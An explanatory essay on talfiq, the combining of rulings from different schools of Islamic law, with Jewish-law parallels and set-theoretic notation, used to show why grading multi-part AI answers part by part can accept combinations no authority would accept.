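# Combining legal opinions: why individually acceptable answers can be unacceptable together

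## What would it mean for acceptable answers to combine freely?

Qualified scholars of Islamic law and of Jewish law have disagreed for centuries without one view displacing the others. Someone who asks whether an act is valid may therefore get several answers, each of which a believer can properly act on. But many jurists in both traditions hold that a person can go wrong by combining such answers, because the result may be something no authority would accept even though each part comes from a respectable one. Muslim jurists discuss this as talfiq. The rabbis of the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic legal debate, object to people who combine the leniencies, or the stringencies, of two authorities who contradict each other. The same problem arises for anyone who grades an AI system's answer to a multi-part question by checking each part against its own list of acceptable answers.

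### Schools of Islamic law and the people who follow them

A school (madhhab) is a tradition of Islamic law with its own body of rulings. Sunni Muslims have four standard schools: Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. They took shape in the ninth and tenth centuries, and by the twelfth almost every jurist belonged to one. Each predominates in different regions (Malikis in North and West Africa, for example, and Hanafis in South and Central Asia), but the four recognise one another as valid. The Amman Message, the widest modern statement of this kind, recognises eight schools, including Shi'i and Ibadi ones. It says the schools disagree only about the "branches" of religion, not its fundamentals, and calls this disagreement a mercy. According to *Amman Message*, published by the Jordanian research institute RISSC, 200 scholars from 50 countries adopted the text unanimously in July 2005.

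*IslamicMMLU* (2026), a multiple-choice test of what language models know about Islam, includes a question on which schools of Islamic law disagree: whether Muslims must pray the five daily prayers in congregation. Shafi'is consider this a communal obligation, which a community meets if enough of its members attend. Malikis only recommend it, while Hanbalis consider it an obligation for each individual. Of two rulings on the same question, the less demanding is called the leniency and the more demanding the stringency. These labels are relative, so the Shafi'i ruling is a stringency compared with the Maliki one and a leniency compared with the Hanbali one. No school is the most lenient on every question, so someone who wants the least demanding rulings might choose them from different schools.

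Most Muslims practise taqlid, which means following a qualified jurist's ruling without deriving it from scripture themselves. *Islamic Jurisprudence, Islamic Law, and Modernity* (Fadel 2023) reviews medieval theorists' arguments for it. One practical argument was that legal reasoning takes years of training, and if every believer had to acquire it, nobody would be left to work the land. The theologian Fakhr al-Din al-Razi pointed out that this holds only for people who accept the difficult sources of law, which are analogy and the solitary reports about the Prophet (those without enough independent transmitters to make them certain). Without those sources, whatever revelation left open would be settled by reason, which anyone can use. Most Sunni jurists did accept the difficult sources, so the practical argument still held for them. The Mu'tazilites of Baghdad, an early theological party,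 rejected taqlid outright, as do some modern Salafi scholars.

Al-Ghazali (d. 1111) made a different argument that matters more here, comparing the lay follower to a judge. A judge must rule on the testimony of upright witnesses even though they may be lying. He does no wrong by this, because he can be certain that the law obliges him to accept their testimony, even when he cannot be certain it is true. In the same way, a layperson who asks a qualified jurist and follows his ruling has met his obligation, even if the jurist is wrong about God's law. In a passage translated in Darul Tahqiq's *Laymen asking Scholars for Proof*, a page that argues for taqlid, al-Ghazali also notes that the Prophet's Companions gave rulings to ordinary people and did not order them to become jurists.

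On this account, two contradictory rulings can both be acceptable without both being true. If two neighbours ask two jurists and get opposite answers, each neighbour has met their obligation. Theorists disagreed about whether every qualified jurist is correct or only one is. But Fadel reports that even those who believed in a single correct answer generally agreed that no human being could tell which it was on controversial points.

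Living jurists change their minds. Al-Ghazali held that a man who had married relying on one jurist's opinion must divorce if that jurist later decided such marriages were invalid. Fadel argues that taqlid could give people stable law only if they followed dead jurists, whose opinions could no longer change. The schools met that need with their settled handbooks of doctrine.

A harder complication arises when the follower knows that the jurists disagree. Al-Qarafi and Ibn Abd al-Salam, both of the thirteenth century, thought he could pick any valid opinion, and they counted an opinion as valid if a judge's ruling based on it would stand. Al-Ghazali and the later Maliki jurist al-Shatibi thought that a follower who picks at will is obeying his own wishes and no longer trying to obey God. They wanted him to compare the jurists' standing, since he could not assess their arguments. On this stricter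 view, the community as a whole still has a list of acceptable answers, but a particular believer may be allowed to follow only one of them.

All of this concerns one question at a time. Al-Ghazali's defence of the follower works because some jurist has considered the act and ruled on it. If the follower relies on one jurist for half of an act and on another for the rest, it is at least unclear whether anyone has ruled on what he did.

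### Named authorities in Jewish law

Rabbinic law has no close counterpart to the four schools, but it does have a record of disputes that names the disputants. The Mishnah, the collection of rabbinic law from around 200 CE on which the Talmud is built, often gives a majority view and then the view of one dissenting rabbi, even though the law follows the majority. It contains two reasons for keeping the dissent. The first, as Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.5* explains, is that a later court may want to rely on the dissenter. Without a recorded dissent, a later court could overturn an earlier one only by exceeding it in both wisdom and number. Rabbi Judah gave the opposite reason, according to Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.6*. He said the record lets a rabbi show anyone who cites the dissenting view that it was rejected.

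The most famous of these disputes are between two groups of early teachers, the House of Hillel (Beit Hillel) and the House of Shammai (Beit Shammai). In the Talmud, they argue for years over whose view is law, until a heavenly voice declares both views "the words of the living God" and then rules for the House of Hillel. According to My Jewish Learning's *Eruvin 13*, the law follows the House of Hillel with rare exceptions, and the Talmud's stated reason is that Hillel's followers were forbearing and taught their opponents' statements as well as their own. Sefaria's *Paradoxes of Oral Torah* includes the medieval commentator Ritva's answer to how a view that forbids something and a view that permits it could both be God's words. He cites the rabbis of France, who explained that when Moses went up to receive the Torah, God gave him forty-nine ways to forbid each thing and forty-nine ways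 to permit it, and left the decision to the sages of each generation.

So a recorded opinion in Jewish law is a candidate, and a further step is needed before a person may act on it today. Later authorities have chosen between the candidates in some disputes but not in others. This differs from the Sunni case, where all four schools are in force at once. A list of acceptable answers that includes both sides of every Talmudic dispute will be much too long.

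The Shema is a declaration of faith that observant Jews recite morning and evening. Beit Hillel allow any posture, and Beit Shammai require reclining for the evening recital, so Hillel's ruling is the leniency. Posen Library's *Conflicting Interpretations of the Law* reproduces a Talmudic story in which Rabbi Ishmael, who had been reclining, sat up to recite just as a colleague who had been sitting upright lay down. When the colleague complained, Ishmael answered that he had followed Beit Hillel while the colleague had followed Beit Shammai, and that he had worried the students might see the colleague's conduct and fix the law accordingly. Hillel's rule would have let Ishmael stay reclining, but he sat up at least in part because of what his colleague was doing.

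### Lists of acceptable answers

People who test AI systems usually compare a model's answer with a single reference answer, which would misrepresent a legal tradition that accepts several. They can instead use a set-valued reference answer, a list of acceptable answers, and give credit for any of them. *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic questions on finance and Islamic commercial law, takes this approach. It reports significant dispute between the schools on 289 items, or 14.4% of the total. The rate was 22% for zakat (obligatory alms, where methods of calculation differ) and 8% for riba (prohibited interest). On the disputed items, the reference answers present the valid alternatives and the rubric gives credit for any legitimate ruling. *IslamicMMLU* has 800 questions in which all four options are valid, each the ruling of a different school, and uses them to measure which school a model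 leans towards.

Disagreement among experts does not always justify listing several acceptable answers. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a paper on calibrating AI judges (models that grade other models' output), separates two causes of disagreement. Raters may disagree because a definition is ambiguous or a rating scale is badly divided, in which case the instructions should be repaired. They may also disagree because of what the paper calls "reasonable pluralism", where competent people differ at a deep level and no rewording will bring them to agree. Most of the legal disputes above are of this second kind. When a grader lists two answers only because the question was unclear, the list hides a fault in the question.

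*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes the closest thing in the AI literature to a method for building such lists. In what the paper calls response-set elicitation, a rater selects every option that seems reasonable. A rater who finds both "yes" and "no" defensible can therefore record both, whereas the ordinary forced-choice format allows only one option and can lose that information. But the rater still works through one item at a time, so the result is a list for each item, with no record of which selections can go together.

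### Item sets, the joint set and the product

Suppose a question has *n* parts. The **item set** for part *i*, written Aᵢ, is the set of answers acceptable for that part taken alone. A complete answer (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) picks one answer for every part. The product A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ is the set of all complete answers that take each part's answer from its own item set. The **joint set**, J, is the set of complete answers that are acceptable as wholes.

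J lies inside the product:

J ⊆ A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

Every complete answer in J belongs to the product of the item sets almost by definition, because each part of an acceptable answer is acceptable in at least that combination and should be listed in its item set. But J need not contain every combination in the product. If it does, so that J = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ, acceptability is *compositional*, meaning that acceptable answers combine freely and a grader can check the whole answer by checking each part. If it doesn't, at least one complete answer passes on every part but fails as a whole.

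The gap can be large. Suppose a question has three parts and the four Sunni schools give four different answers to each part. Every item set has four members, and the product has 4³ = 64. If an answer is acceptable only when a single school would give all of it, J has 4 members, and the other 60 are composite answers (complete answers whose parts come from different authorities) that a grader should reject. If any combination is acceptable, J has all 64. Real questions are less extreme because the schools agree on a great deal, but the item sets are still identical in the two cases, so nobody can work out J from the item sets alone.

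Traffic gives a case with no religion in it. A country may have its people drive on the left or on the right, and plenty of countries do each. Two drivers approach each other on the same road. Each may keep left or keep right, taken alone, so A₁ = A₂ = {left, right}, and the product has four members. Only two of them are safe:

J = {(left, left), (right, right)}

In the other two combinations the cars meet head-on, and a grader who marked each driver separately would give both full marks.

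If the two drivers were on separate islands with no road between them, the item sets would be the same, but all four combinations would be safe and J would equal the full product. J shrinks because of a connection between the parts, here a shared road, so determining J requires knowing which parts are connected. In law, the corresponding question is which stretch of conduct has to be acceptable as a whole. It might be a single prayer, a purchase and the later resale of the same goods, or everything a person does in a lifetime.

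The comparison fails in one important respect. Anyone can see that a head-on collision is a bad outcome, but qualified jurists disagree about whether a prayer assembled from two schools' rulings is invalid, because that is itself a legal question. So there may be no single J to look up, only the J of jurists who forbid mixing, the J of those who permit it, and several in between. The questions to settle are therefore when J is smaller than the product and who says so. A grader who has only the item sets must then decide what to do about it.

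## What is talfiq, and which combinations count as it?

Talfiq was originally a tailoring term for stitching the edges of two pieces of cloth together so that they match. Salimi Pour, Ziaei and Marivani (2020), in *The Jurisprudential Verdict of Combination of Fatwas in the Four Sunni Schools*, date its legal use to about the eleventh century, well after the founders of the four schools had died. Jurists apply the term to a follower who combines legal opinions, but they disagree about how badly the result has to fail to count as talfiq.

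### How strict the definition is

Rasheed, writing as a Shafi'i, defines talfiq in *What is the proof for the unlawfulness of talfiq?* as joining the opinions of two qualified jurists, in worship or business, to produce "a composed ruling which neither of the two imams agree with". (An imam here is a leading jurist, such as the founder of a school.) Under his argument, a follower can check an act by describing all of it to each mufti (a jurist who answers legal questions) whose opinion he used. If none of them could call it valid, because each finds one of his own conditions missing, the act is talfiq.

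Karamali's definition in *Talfiq (invalidly Mixing Between Madhabs)* is stricter. It requires the result to be unacceptable to all qualified jurists, including those whose opinions the follower never used. The Damascene jurist Abd al-Ghani al-Nabulsi (d. 1731) used nearly the same criterion. According to Spevack's (2018) summary of a chapter of al-Nabulsi's treatise on the subject, al-Nabulsi thought that someone who combines opinions in this way creates a "fifth school", because no mufti from any of the four existing schools would accept what he did.

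The difference matters when a third school is involved. V(*s*) is the set of complete answers that school *s* accepts. Suppose a follower builds a composite answer *x* from Hanafi and Shafi'i rulings.

- Rasheed: *x* is talfiq if it is outside V(Hanafi) and outside V(Shafi'i).
- Karamali: *x* is talfiq if it is outside V(*s*) for every school *s*.

If Malikis happen to accept *x*, it is talfiq for Rasheed and not for Karamali.

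Other writers use the word much more loosely. *Studi Komparasi antara Legalitas Talfīq dalam Qaḍiyyah Tunggal Perspektif Ibnu al-Himām al-Hanafi* (Alawy and Ubaidillah, 2025) defines it as performing a single act of worship or a single transaction by two schools' conceptions of it. Jamaludin and Buang define it as mixing scholars' opinions on a specific problem without being bound to any school. Under these definitions, a combination can count as talfiq without anyone rejecting the result. For example, a Hanafi who washes by Hanafi rules and adds a step that only Malikis require would be doing talfiq, even if both schools accepted the washing.

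The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Exemption and its Ruling* (1993), a resolution by a council of jurists from across the Muslim world, separates the definition from the prohibition. The English text is rough, but the definition is close to Rasheed's: a follower handles a single matter with two or more linked parts in a way that none of the jurists he follows in it held. The Academy then forbids talfiq in five cases:

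- it lets people take concessions merely because they want them, or breaks the Academy's other rules on concessions;
- it overturns a judge's ruling;
- it undoes an act that the person has already carried out by following one opinion;
- it goes against a consensus, or against what a consensus implies;
- it produces a compound that no qualified jurist approves.

The Academy's list of forbidden cases makes sense only if some talfiq is allowed, so the Academy must be using the word for a kind of combination that may or may not be wrong. Rasheed and Karamali call a combination talfiq only if it is wrong. Two jurists could therefore disagree about the sentence "talfiq is sometimes permissible" and still agree about every actual case, although many jurists disagree about the cases too.

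Rasheed's definition is the most convenient for checking a composite answer because it requires only the views of the authorities whose opinions went into the answer, whereas Karamali's requires a search through every other authority's views.

All these definitions concern followers. Rasheed points out that a jurist who can derive rulings himself (a mujtahid) has to act on his own conclusions. If the evidence led him to agree with the Shafi'is on one point and the Hanafis on another, he could act on both rulings, although a layperson who copied the same two from books could not. The glossary entry *concoction by a mujtahid* uses the word talfiq for what a mujtahid does when he combines two earlier scholars' views into a new position. The more usual name, according to the entry, is "introducing a third view", which means taking a new position after earlier scholars had divided into exactly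 two positions.

### Bleeding and touching

Muslims wash in a set way before prayer. This ablution (wudu) lasts until something breaks it, and the schools of law disagree about what does. The standard example of talfiq uses two of those disagreements.

| | Hanafi ruling | Shafi'i ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | Breaks ablution | Does not break it |
| Touching a person of the opposite sex | Does not break it | Breaks ablution |

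In Hellyer's version, in *Clarifying the Issue of Talfiq in Islamic Law*, a man performs an ablution that only Hanafis and Shafi'is would accept. He bleeds, and considers his ablution intact because Shafi'is say bleeding does not break it. Later he touches his wife, and considers it intact because Hanafis say touching her does not break it. But a Hanafi would say that his ablution ended when he bled, and a Shafi'i would say that it ended when he touched his wife, so both would tell him to wash again before praying.

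In item-set notation, each part has the answers {breaks, does not break}, so the product has four pairs. If we write each pair as (bleeding, touching), the Hanafi answer is (breaks, does not break) and the Shafi'i answer is (does not break, breaks). The man relied on (does not break, does not break). He can cite a school for each half, but neither school accepts the pair.

The rules in the table have conditions, so a small change in the facts can remove the problem. Patel, in *What Is Talfiq, and How Does One Determine an Act When Combining*, follows the Hanafi scholar Taqi Usmani in specifying *flowing* blood, so a graze that does not run would not break ablution for Hanafis. The Hanafi rule on touching has an exception: Abu Hanifa, the school's founder, held that intimate contact between naked bodies does break ablution. The Shafi'i rule covers skin contact with someone the person could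 lawfully marry or has married, which includes a man's wife but not his sister. If he bleeds and then touches his sister's hand, Shafi'is accept his ablution, provided he washed by their rules, so he has not combined the two schools' opinions.

Talfiq also requires both events to happen. A man who believes both leniencies but has only bled still has an ablution that Shafi'is accept. It is a little odd that the touch alone then makes him guilty of talfiq, since his beliefs about ablution have not changed.

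The other two schools complicate the example further. Ab. Ghani (2008), in *Pandangan Mazhab Fiqh dalam Kes Batal Wuduk Apabila Bersentuh*, reports that the preferred Maliki and Hanbali view of touching, which a minority of Shafi'is share, differs from the main Shafi'i view. Malikis and Hanbalis generally ask whether the touch involved desire. Malikis also usually agree with Shafi'is about bleeding from a wound. So if a man washes in a way that satisfies Malikis, bleeds, and brushes his wife's hand without desire, Malikis would probably accept his ablution, even though he justified it by combining a Hanafi ruling with a Shafi'i one. This is talfiq under Rasheed's definition but not under Karamali's. Hellyer avoids the difficulty by starting with an ablution that Malikis and Hanbalis would already have rejected. Many retellings omit that detail, and without it the claim that no school accepts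 the result is doubtful.

Al-Nabulsi gave an example of an ablution that is invalid in all four schools. A man takes water from a tank of a certain size (about 216 litres, on some calculations) into which something impure has fallen without changing the water's taste, smell or colour. He washes without intending it as an ablution, in the wrong order, with pauses, without rubbing his limbs and without pronouncing the name of God. According to Spevack, a Hanafi judge would reject the ablution because of the water, a Shafi'i because of the missing intention and the order, a Maliki because of the pauses and the lack of rubbing, and a Hanbali because the man did not pronounce the name of God.

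A person doesn't have to collect leniencies from every school to end up with an ablution that all four call void. In this man's case, the Hanafi judge objects only to the water, and none of the other judges objects to it. Someone could therefore get the same result by following Hanafi rules for the entire washing and borrowing one ruling about which water is clean.

The same thing can happen within a single prayer. In a case that Salimi Pour and colleagues describe, a desert traveller without water purifies himself with earth. While praying, he omits the upright pause after bowing, which Shafi'is require and Hanafis do not. He then sees water and continues praying, because Shafi'is hold that seeing water during the prayer does not cancel the purification with earth. Hanafis hold that it does. Shafi'is therefore consider the prayer invalid because he omitted the pause, and Hanafis consider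 it invalid because he saw water.

### A marriage without guardian, witnesses or dower

In the other stock example, from family law, a couple marry without the bride's guardian, without witnesses and without a dower, the payment a husband owes his wife. They are usually said to follow a different school on each point, but each school waives less than the example suggests.

| Missing element | School they follow | What that school accepts |
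|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Hanafi | A sane adult woman may contract her own marriage, though her guardian can object to an unsuitable husband |
| Witnesses | Maliki | The couple may make the contract without witnesses, but need them before consummating the marriage |
| Dower | Shafi'i | The contract need not name a dower, but the wife can then claim a fair one |

No school really waives the dower. All four accept a marriage contract that omits it, but then entitle the wife to what women in her position normally receive. Malikis also treat the contract as defective if the couple agree that there will never be a dower.

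The contract as a whole is void in all four schools. Hanafis reject it because it had no witnesses, Malikis because the bride had no guardian, and Shafi'is because they require both. Hanbalis also require both on their main view, although the couple never relied on a Hanbali opinion. The marriage is therefore talfiq on both Rasheed's definition and Karamali's. It is a clearer example than the ablution because it requires no special assumptions about what else the couple did.

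The silence about the dower does not affect the result, so only two of the three borrowed rulings make the marriage void. The contract would still be void if the couple had named a dower, and every school would accept the marriage if the dower were the only thing missing. Finding witnesses later would not make the marriage valid, since the Malikis would still object to the missing guardian and the Hanafis require witnesses at the contract itself.

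The couple could have used either leniency by itself. Under Hanafi law, the bride could have contracted the marriage herself in front of two witnesses. Under Maliki law, her guardian could have contracted it, with the witnesses coming afterwards.

### Choosing a school for a whole question

Takhayyur means selecting another school's ruling. People often confuse it with talfiq because both involve more than one school, but in takhayyur a person adopts the whole of another school's answer to a question. Al-Nabulsi allowed ordinary believers to pray as Hanafis, fast as Shafi'is, pay alms as Malikis and make the pilgrimage as Hanbalis, provided they met all of the chosen school's requirements for each act. Karamali says a person could even pray the dawn prayer as a Hanafi, the noon prayer as a Shafi'i, the afternoon prayer as a Hanbali and the sunset prayer as a Maliki. All four prayers would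 count, because at least one school accepts each prayer from beginning to end.

Legislators have used takhayyur on a large scale. Several countries whose people are not mainly Hanafi have adopted the Hanafi rule that an adult woman can contract her own marriage. Several countries whose people are not mainly Maliki have adopted the Maliki rule that a wife can have a judge dissolve her marriage because her husband has harmed her.

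Jurists have disagreed about how freely a person may leave their own school on a particular question. The fourteenth-century Shafi'i jurist Taqi al-Din al-Subki accepted three reasons for doing so: believing that the other school is right, being cautious, and being in need. Accounts of the position of al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century authority of the same school, conflict. Spevack lists him among those who allowed switching only in cases of need, while Hellyer quotes him as saying that the evidence does not oblige a layperson to follow any particular school. He may have been reporting his school's position in one place and giving his own in the other.

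Another question is what the follower has to believe about the opinion. Al-Nabulsi thought a person could validly follow an opinion he considered weaker than his own school's. Hellyer says the follower must at least consider it valid and possibly correct, and that someone convinced of the opposite view cannot honestly intend to act on it. This makes switching harder for people who have studied more. Hellyer cites the Shafi'i jurist al-Kurdi, who preferred a less reliable opinion from one's own school to another school's opinion, because opinions within a school rest on the same legal method.

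Takhayyur becomes talfiq when a ruling borrowed from another school covers only part of a matter and the rest of the matter violates that school's conditions. Whether this happens depends on where one matter ends and the next begins, and jurists disagree even about whether an ablution and the prayer that follows it are one matter or two.

### Hunting for concessions

Someone who searches the schools for the easiest ruling on each question is hunting for concessions (tatabbu' al-rukhas). Salimi Pour and colleagues claim that everyone who does this commits talfiq, but that not everyone who commits talfiq hunts for concessions. The first claim seems wrong on any definition that confines talfiq to a single matter. A man who follows one school on fasting and another on alms, because each is the easiest on that question, has hunted for concessions, but each act is valid in the school he followed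 for it.

The second half is right. Suppose a woman asks the nearest mufti, who happens to be a Shafi'i, about bleeding. A year later she asks another, who happens to be a Hanafi, about touching. She wanted correct answers and was not looking for easy ones. If she then bleeds, touches her husband and prays without washing again, she has combined the two rulings just as Hellyer's man did.

Jurists also describe different consequences for talfiq and concession-hunting. Those who forbid talfiq say it makes the act void, whereas concession-hunting is a fault in the person. Karamali cites the sixteenth-century Shafi'i authority Ibn Hajar al-Haytami, who held that someone who follows other schools without need, only to find the easy way out, is sinful and becomes corrupt. Hellyer says the issue with concession-hunting is less whether leaving one's school is valid than how seriously the person takes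 their religion. In a treatise that the Saudi justice ministry's journal printed in 2014, the Hanafi jurist al-Shurunbulali (d. 1659) lists the two prohibitions separately: a person who follows other schools must not combine them in a way that violates consensus, and must not hunt for their concessions.

Most legal theorists forbade the practice, including al-Ghazali and al-Shatibi, who objected to following one's own wishes. But Salimi Pour and colleagues report that some Hanafis, including al-Sarakhsi and Ibn al-Humam, allowed it without restriction, and that a third group allowed it on conditions. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy also sets conditions. It accepts taking the less restrictive opinion if that opinion is not aberrant, the person needs relief from some hardship, and the person is competent to choose or relies on someone who is. The choice must also avoid the forbidden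 kinds of talfiq and must not be a pretext for something unlawful, and the person must feel at ease with it.

Several of these conditions concern motive or need, so nobody can check them by reading a ruling. A single answer giving the most lenient opinion might come from a concession-hunter or from a mufti who knows that the questioner is ill. But a grader who knows the facts and the schools' rules can identify talfiq by establishing that an act fails in both schools, without knowing why anyone chose it.

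### Meeting every school's conditions at once

The remaining combination in the ablution case is (breaks, breaks). A man who has bled and touched his wife takes the strict ruling from each school, washes again and prays. Like the man in Hellyer's example, he has drawn on two schools within a single act, but both schools accept his prayer.

Al-Nabulsi's example can also be reversed. Suppose someone uses clean water, intends the ablution, pronounces the name of God, washes in the right order, rubs the limbs and does not pause. This ablution combines requirements from several schools and satisfies all of them, so none of his four judges' objections applies. If mixing sources were itself the fault, this ablution would be as bad as the first. The fault must therefore lie in the requirements that the first one leaves out.

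Jurists call this stepping outside the disagreement (al-khuruj min al-khilaf), and many recommend it. Al-Nabulsi applied it to the theory of following as well as to washing. He did not require people to believe that the opinion they followed was the stronger one, but he thought it better if they did, because that would also satisfy the jurists who require it. Salimi Pour and colleagues report that some Shafi'is, such as al-Qalyubi, permit talfiq when it meets all the conditions of the schools that the person follows in the matter. Under Rasheed's definition, such a combination would not be talfiq. The Egyptian Sufi al-Sha'rani went further and held that the spiritually strong should always follow the stricter opinion among the schools. He offered this as a discipline for certain people at a certain stage of their training, not as law for everyone.

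My Religion Islam's *How to imitate the Maliki Madhhab?* recommends a less ambitious form of the practice to Hanafis who follow Maliki rules because of problems such as a chronic discharge. It advises them to perform the acts that either school considers compulsory and to avoid whatever either considers invalidating. They presumably cannot meet the Hanafi condition that led them to follow Maliki rules, but they can still meet the other Hanafi conditions.

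A combination can be acceptable as an act but not as a ruling. A man who washes after bleeding and again after touching someone does nothing that either school rejects. But if a mufti rules that bleeding and touching both break ablution, Hanafis will say that touching someone does not require washing, and Shafi'is will say that bleeding does not. He can avoid the problem by saying that washing in both cases will satisfy both schools, because this recommends the cautious act without attributing the combined ruling to anyone.

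A person also cannot always satisfy every school. Patel answers a questioner who hoped to meet both Hanafi and Maliki requirements in prayer and asked about witr, a night prayer. Hanafis consider witr necessary and Malikis only recommend it, so a person who prays it every night satisfies both on that point. But Malikis pray two units that end with a greeting and then a single unit with its own greeting, while Hanafis pray three units together with one greeting at the end. A worshipper cannot both give and omit the greeting after the second unit, so anyone who prays witr has to choose between the two forms.

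## Why do jurists disagree about whether talfiq is allowed?

Jurists who forbid talfiq and those who permit it disagree about whether a school's objection counts against someone who followed a different school on that point. They mostly agree about what each school requires. Both sides can accept that Hanafis object to the man's ablution because he bled and that Shafi'is object because he touched his wife.

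### Asking every mufti about the whole act

Al-Nabulsi opposed talfiq but accepted the saying that ordinary people have no school. Spevack explains that al-Nabulsi took this to mean they have no single, fixed school. On any given issue, their school is that of the mufti who answered them, and in Cairo that mufti could come from any of the four. So an ordinary believer always follows some school, even if it changes from one issue to the next. But a man who commits talfiq follows none, because no mufti from any of the four schools would call his prayer valid.

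Rasheed draws the same conclusion about followers but exempts jurists who can derive rulings themselves. A follower must follow a jurist, and if none of the jurists he relied on would approve of what he did, he has invented his own school without the training to do so.

The argument has two premises:

1. A follower's act is valid only if at least one jurist he relied on would call the whole act valid.
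2. When an act is talfiq, none of them would.

The second premise is true by Rasheed's definition of talfiq, so the dispute is about the first. Tahir (2023), in *Telfik'in İcma ile İlişkisi, Onun Gerçekleşme şekli ve Mezheblerin Buna Yaklaşımı*, reports a reply that denies the first premise on the grounds that no proof from revelation obliges a person to follow one jurist on all the conditions of an act. On this view, if jurists may legitimately differ about each condition, a follower may take each from a different jurist.

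The other reply is about what the muftis would really say. *Analisis Pandangan Golongan Yang Menyokong dan Menentang Penggunaan Talfīq dalam Perundangan Islam* (Jamaludin and Buang, 2017) reports that supporters of talfiq think breaking a school's rule makes an act void only for someone who is following that school on that rule. They point out that Malikis do not declare Shafi'i marriages void over the dower, and Shafi'is do not declare Maliki marriages void for lack of witnesses, although they would if they applied their own rules strictly. Each school therefore already excuses people who break its rules when they are following another school.

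Opponents answer that the schools excuse only people who meet all the conditions of the school they follow. A Maliki recognises a Shafi'i marriage because it is complete under Shafi'i law. A person who commits talfiq follows a school on one point but breaks its conditions on another.

The ablution of the man who bled and touched his wife is invalid under Hanafi rules, but whether he did his duty by following the Shafi'is about bleeding is a separate question. When a Shafi'i has bled, a Hanafi mufti regularly says that the ablution is invalid under Hanafi rules but that the man did his duty. The argument against talfiq works only if the mufti must say that someone who mixed schools did not do his duty, which is what the two sides disagree about. But the marriage example doesn't prove that talfiq is allowed, because every marriage in it is complete under one school.

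The two versions of the argument also give different results when a school that the follower never consulted would accept his act. Tahir describes a man who washes without rubbing his limbs, as Shafi'is allow, and then touches a woman without desire, which Malikis allow. Malikis reject his ablution because he did not rub, and Shafi'is reject it because of the touch, but Hanafis would accept it. Al-Qarafi thought this kind of talfiq was still forbidden. Ibn Abd al-Salam and another Shafi'i jurist, Ibn Daqiq al-Id (d. 1302), thought it was allowed. The early twentieth-century Turkish jurist Seyyid Bey found al-Qarafi's view more logical, since the prayer would be valid for someone following the Hanafis and this man was not following them. The drawback of al-Qarafi's view is that two men can wash in the same way and only one can pray, depending on whose opinion each had in mind.

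Al-Nabulsi and Rasheed both call talfiq playing with religion. Sezer (2019), in *Telfîk ve Hükmü*, quotes the Turkish scholar Hayreddin Karaman's reply that nobody can play with religion unintentionally. That seems right, so the charge doesn't apply to people who mix schools by accident. But it doesn't show that their prayers are valid, because a sincere person can pray without a valid ablution.

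### If only one answer is true

Jamaludin and Buang trace another argument to a treatise against talfiq by the Hanbali jurist al-Saffarini (d. 1774). He held that God's law has a single answer to each question, and that someone who follows a school should believe its view is correct and the opposing view is wrong, though it might be right. On this reasoning, a person who mixes the two schools combines what he believes is true with what he believes is false. Supporters of talfiq reply that nobody can identify the true answer with certainty, so the mixed result may be God's law.

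The reply is correct, but a mixed act still has a worse chance of being objectively valid. Suppose each of the two leniencies in the ablution case has an even chance of being true, independently of the other. A man who follows the Hanafis washes again after bleeding. If he then touches his wife and prays, his ablution is intact as long as touching does not break it, which has a probability of 1/2. The ablution of a man who relies on both leniencies is intact only if both are true, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The numbers depend on the probabilities assumed, but two leniencies are never more likely to be true together than either is alone.

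How much the lower probability matters depends on what a follower owes God. According to al-Ghazali, a follower meets his obligation by following a qualified jurist, even if the jurist is wrong. If so, the lower probability is not a problem by itself, and the question is again whether following two jurists within one act counts as following a qualified jurist.

### Does talfiq create a third view?

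Opponents also appeal to the consensus-based rule against introducing a third view. Many legal theorists say that when jurists divide into exactly two positions, they agree that the answer is one of the two, so a later jurist who takes a third position contradicts them all.

Jamaludin and Buang give the example of a pregnant widow, who must wait before she can remarry. Some jurists held that she waits until she gives birth, and others that she waits until the birth or until four months and ten days have passed, whichever is later. Under the rule, no later jurist can say that she waits three months. Opponents of talfiq argue that someone who combines two schools also arrives at a position that neither school held. Jamaludin and Buang's earlier literature review, *Penggunaan Konsep Talfīq Sebagai Salah Satu Kaedah Penyelesaian Hukum Syarak* (2016), reports that al-Nabulsi quoted jurists who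 based a consensus against talfiq on this rule.

According to Sezer, early Hanafi theorists including al-Sarakhsi and al-Bazdawi rejected third views altogether, as did the Shafi'i theologian al-Juwayni. Al-Ghazali thought they were inferring too much. Knowing of two positions doesn't show that there were only two. We would have to know that every qualified jurist of the generation had considered the question and that none had said anything else. Salimi Pour and colleagues report that most theorists also hesitate to treat silence as agreement. A jurist who defended one of two positions may never have thought about a third.

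The Hanafi theorist Sadr al-Shari'a (d. 1346) gave the most developed version of a narrower rule. Under this rule, a third view is void only if it denies a single, actual ruling of law that the two earlier positions share. Sezer gives several examples.

| Question | The two positions | What they share | A third view that denies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a grandfather inherit alongside the dead person's siblings? | He takes everything; he shares with them | He inherits something | The siblings take everything |
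| What must someone do after bleeding from a wound? | Repeat the ablution; only clean the place | Some washing is necessary | No washing is necessary |
| Who can marry off an adult virgin without her consent? | Both her father and her grandfather; neither of them | The two men have the same power | Her grandfather can and her father cannot |

If the earlier positions have no point in common, a third view is acceptable. Jamaludin and Buang give the example of an animal whose slaughterer did not say God's name. One position is that people may always eat the meat, and the other is that they never may. A third jurist can agree with the first position if the slaughterer forgot and with the second if he left the name out on purpose.

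Supporters of talfiq say that the ablution case is like this one. Hanafis and Shafi'is disagree about both bleeding and touching, so neither question has a shared answer to deny. Sezer reports this conclusion both for the view that neither event breaks ablution and for the view that both do. Each view agrees with one school about bleeding and with the other about touching.

But the schools do seem to agree that a man who has bled and touched his wife needs to wash again. If B stands for "bleeding breaks ablution" and T for "touching breaks ablution", the Hanafi position is (B and not T), and the Shafi'i position is (not B and T). Both imply (B or T), so he has to wash again under either. The lenient combination, (not B and not T), denies this.

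Opponents can't count everything that both positions imply, though. Both also imply (not both B and T), so the strict combination would breach consensus too. Both even imply that either the Hanafi position or the Shafi'i position is correct, which every third view denies. If all shared implications counted, Sadr al-Shari'a's narrower rule would forbid exactly what the original rule forbade.

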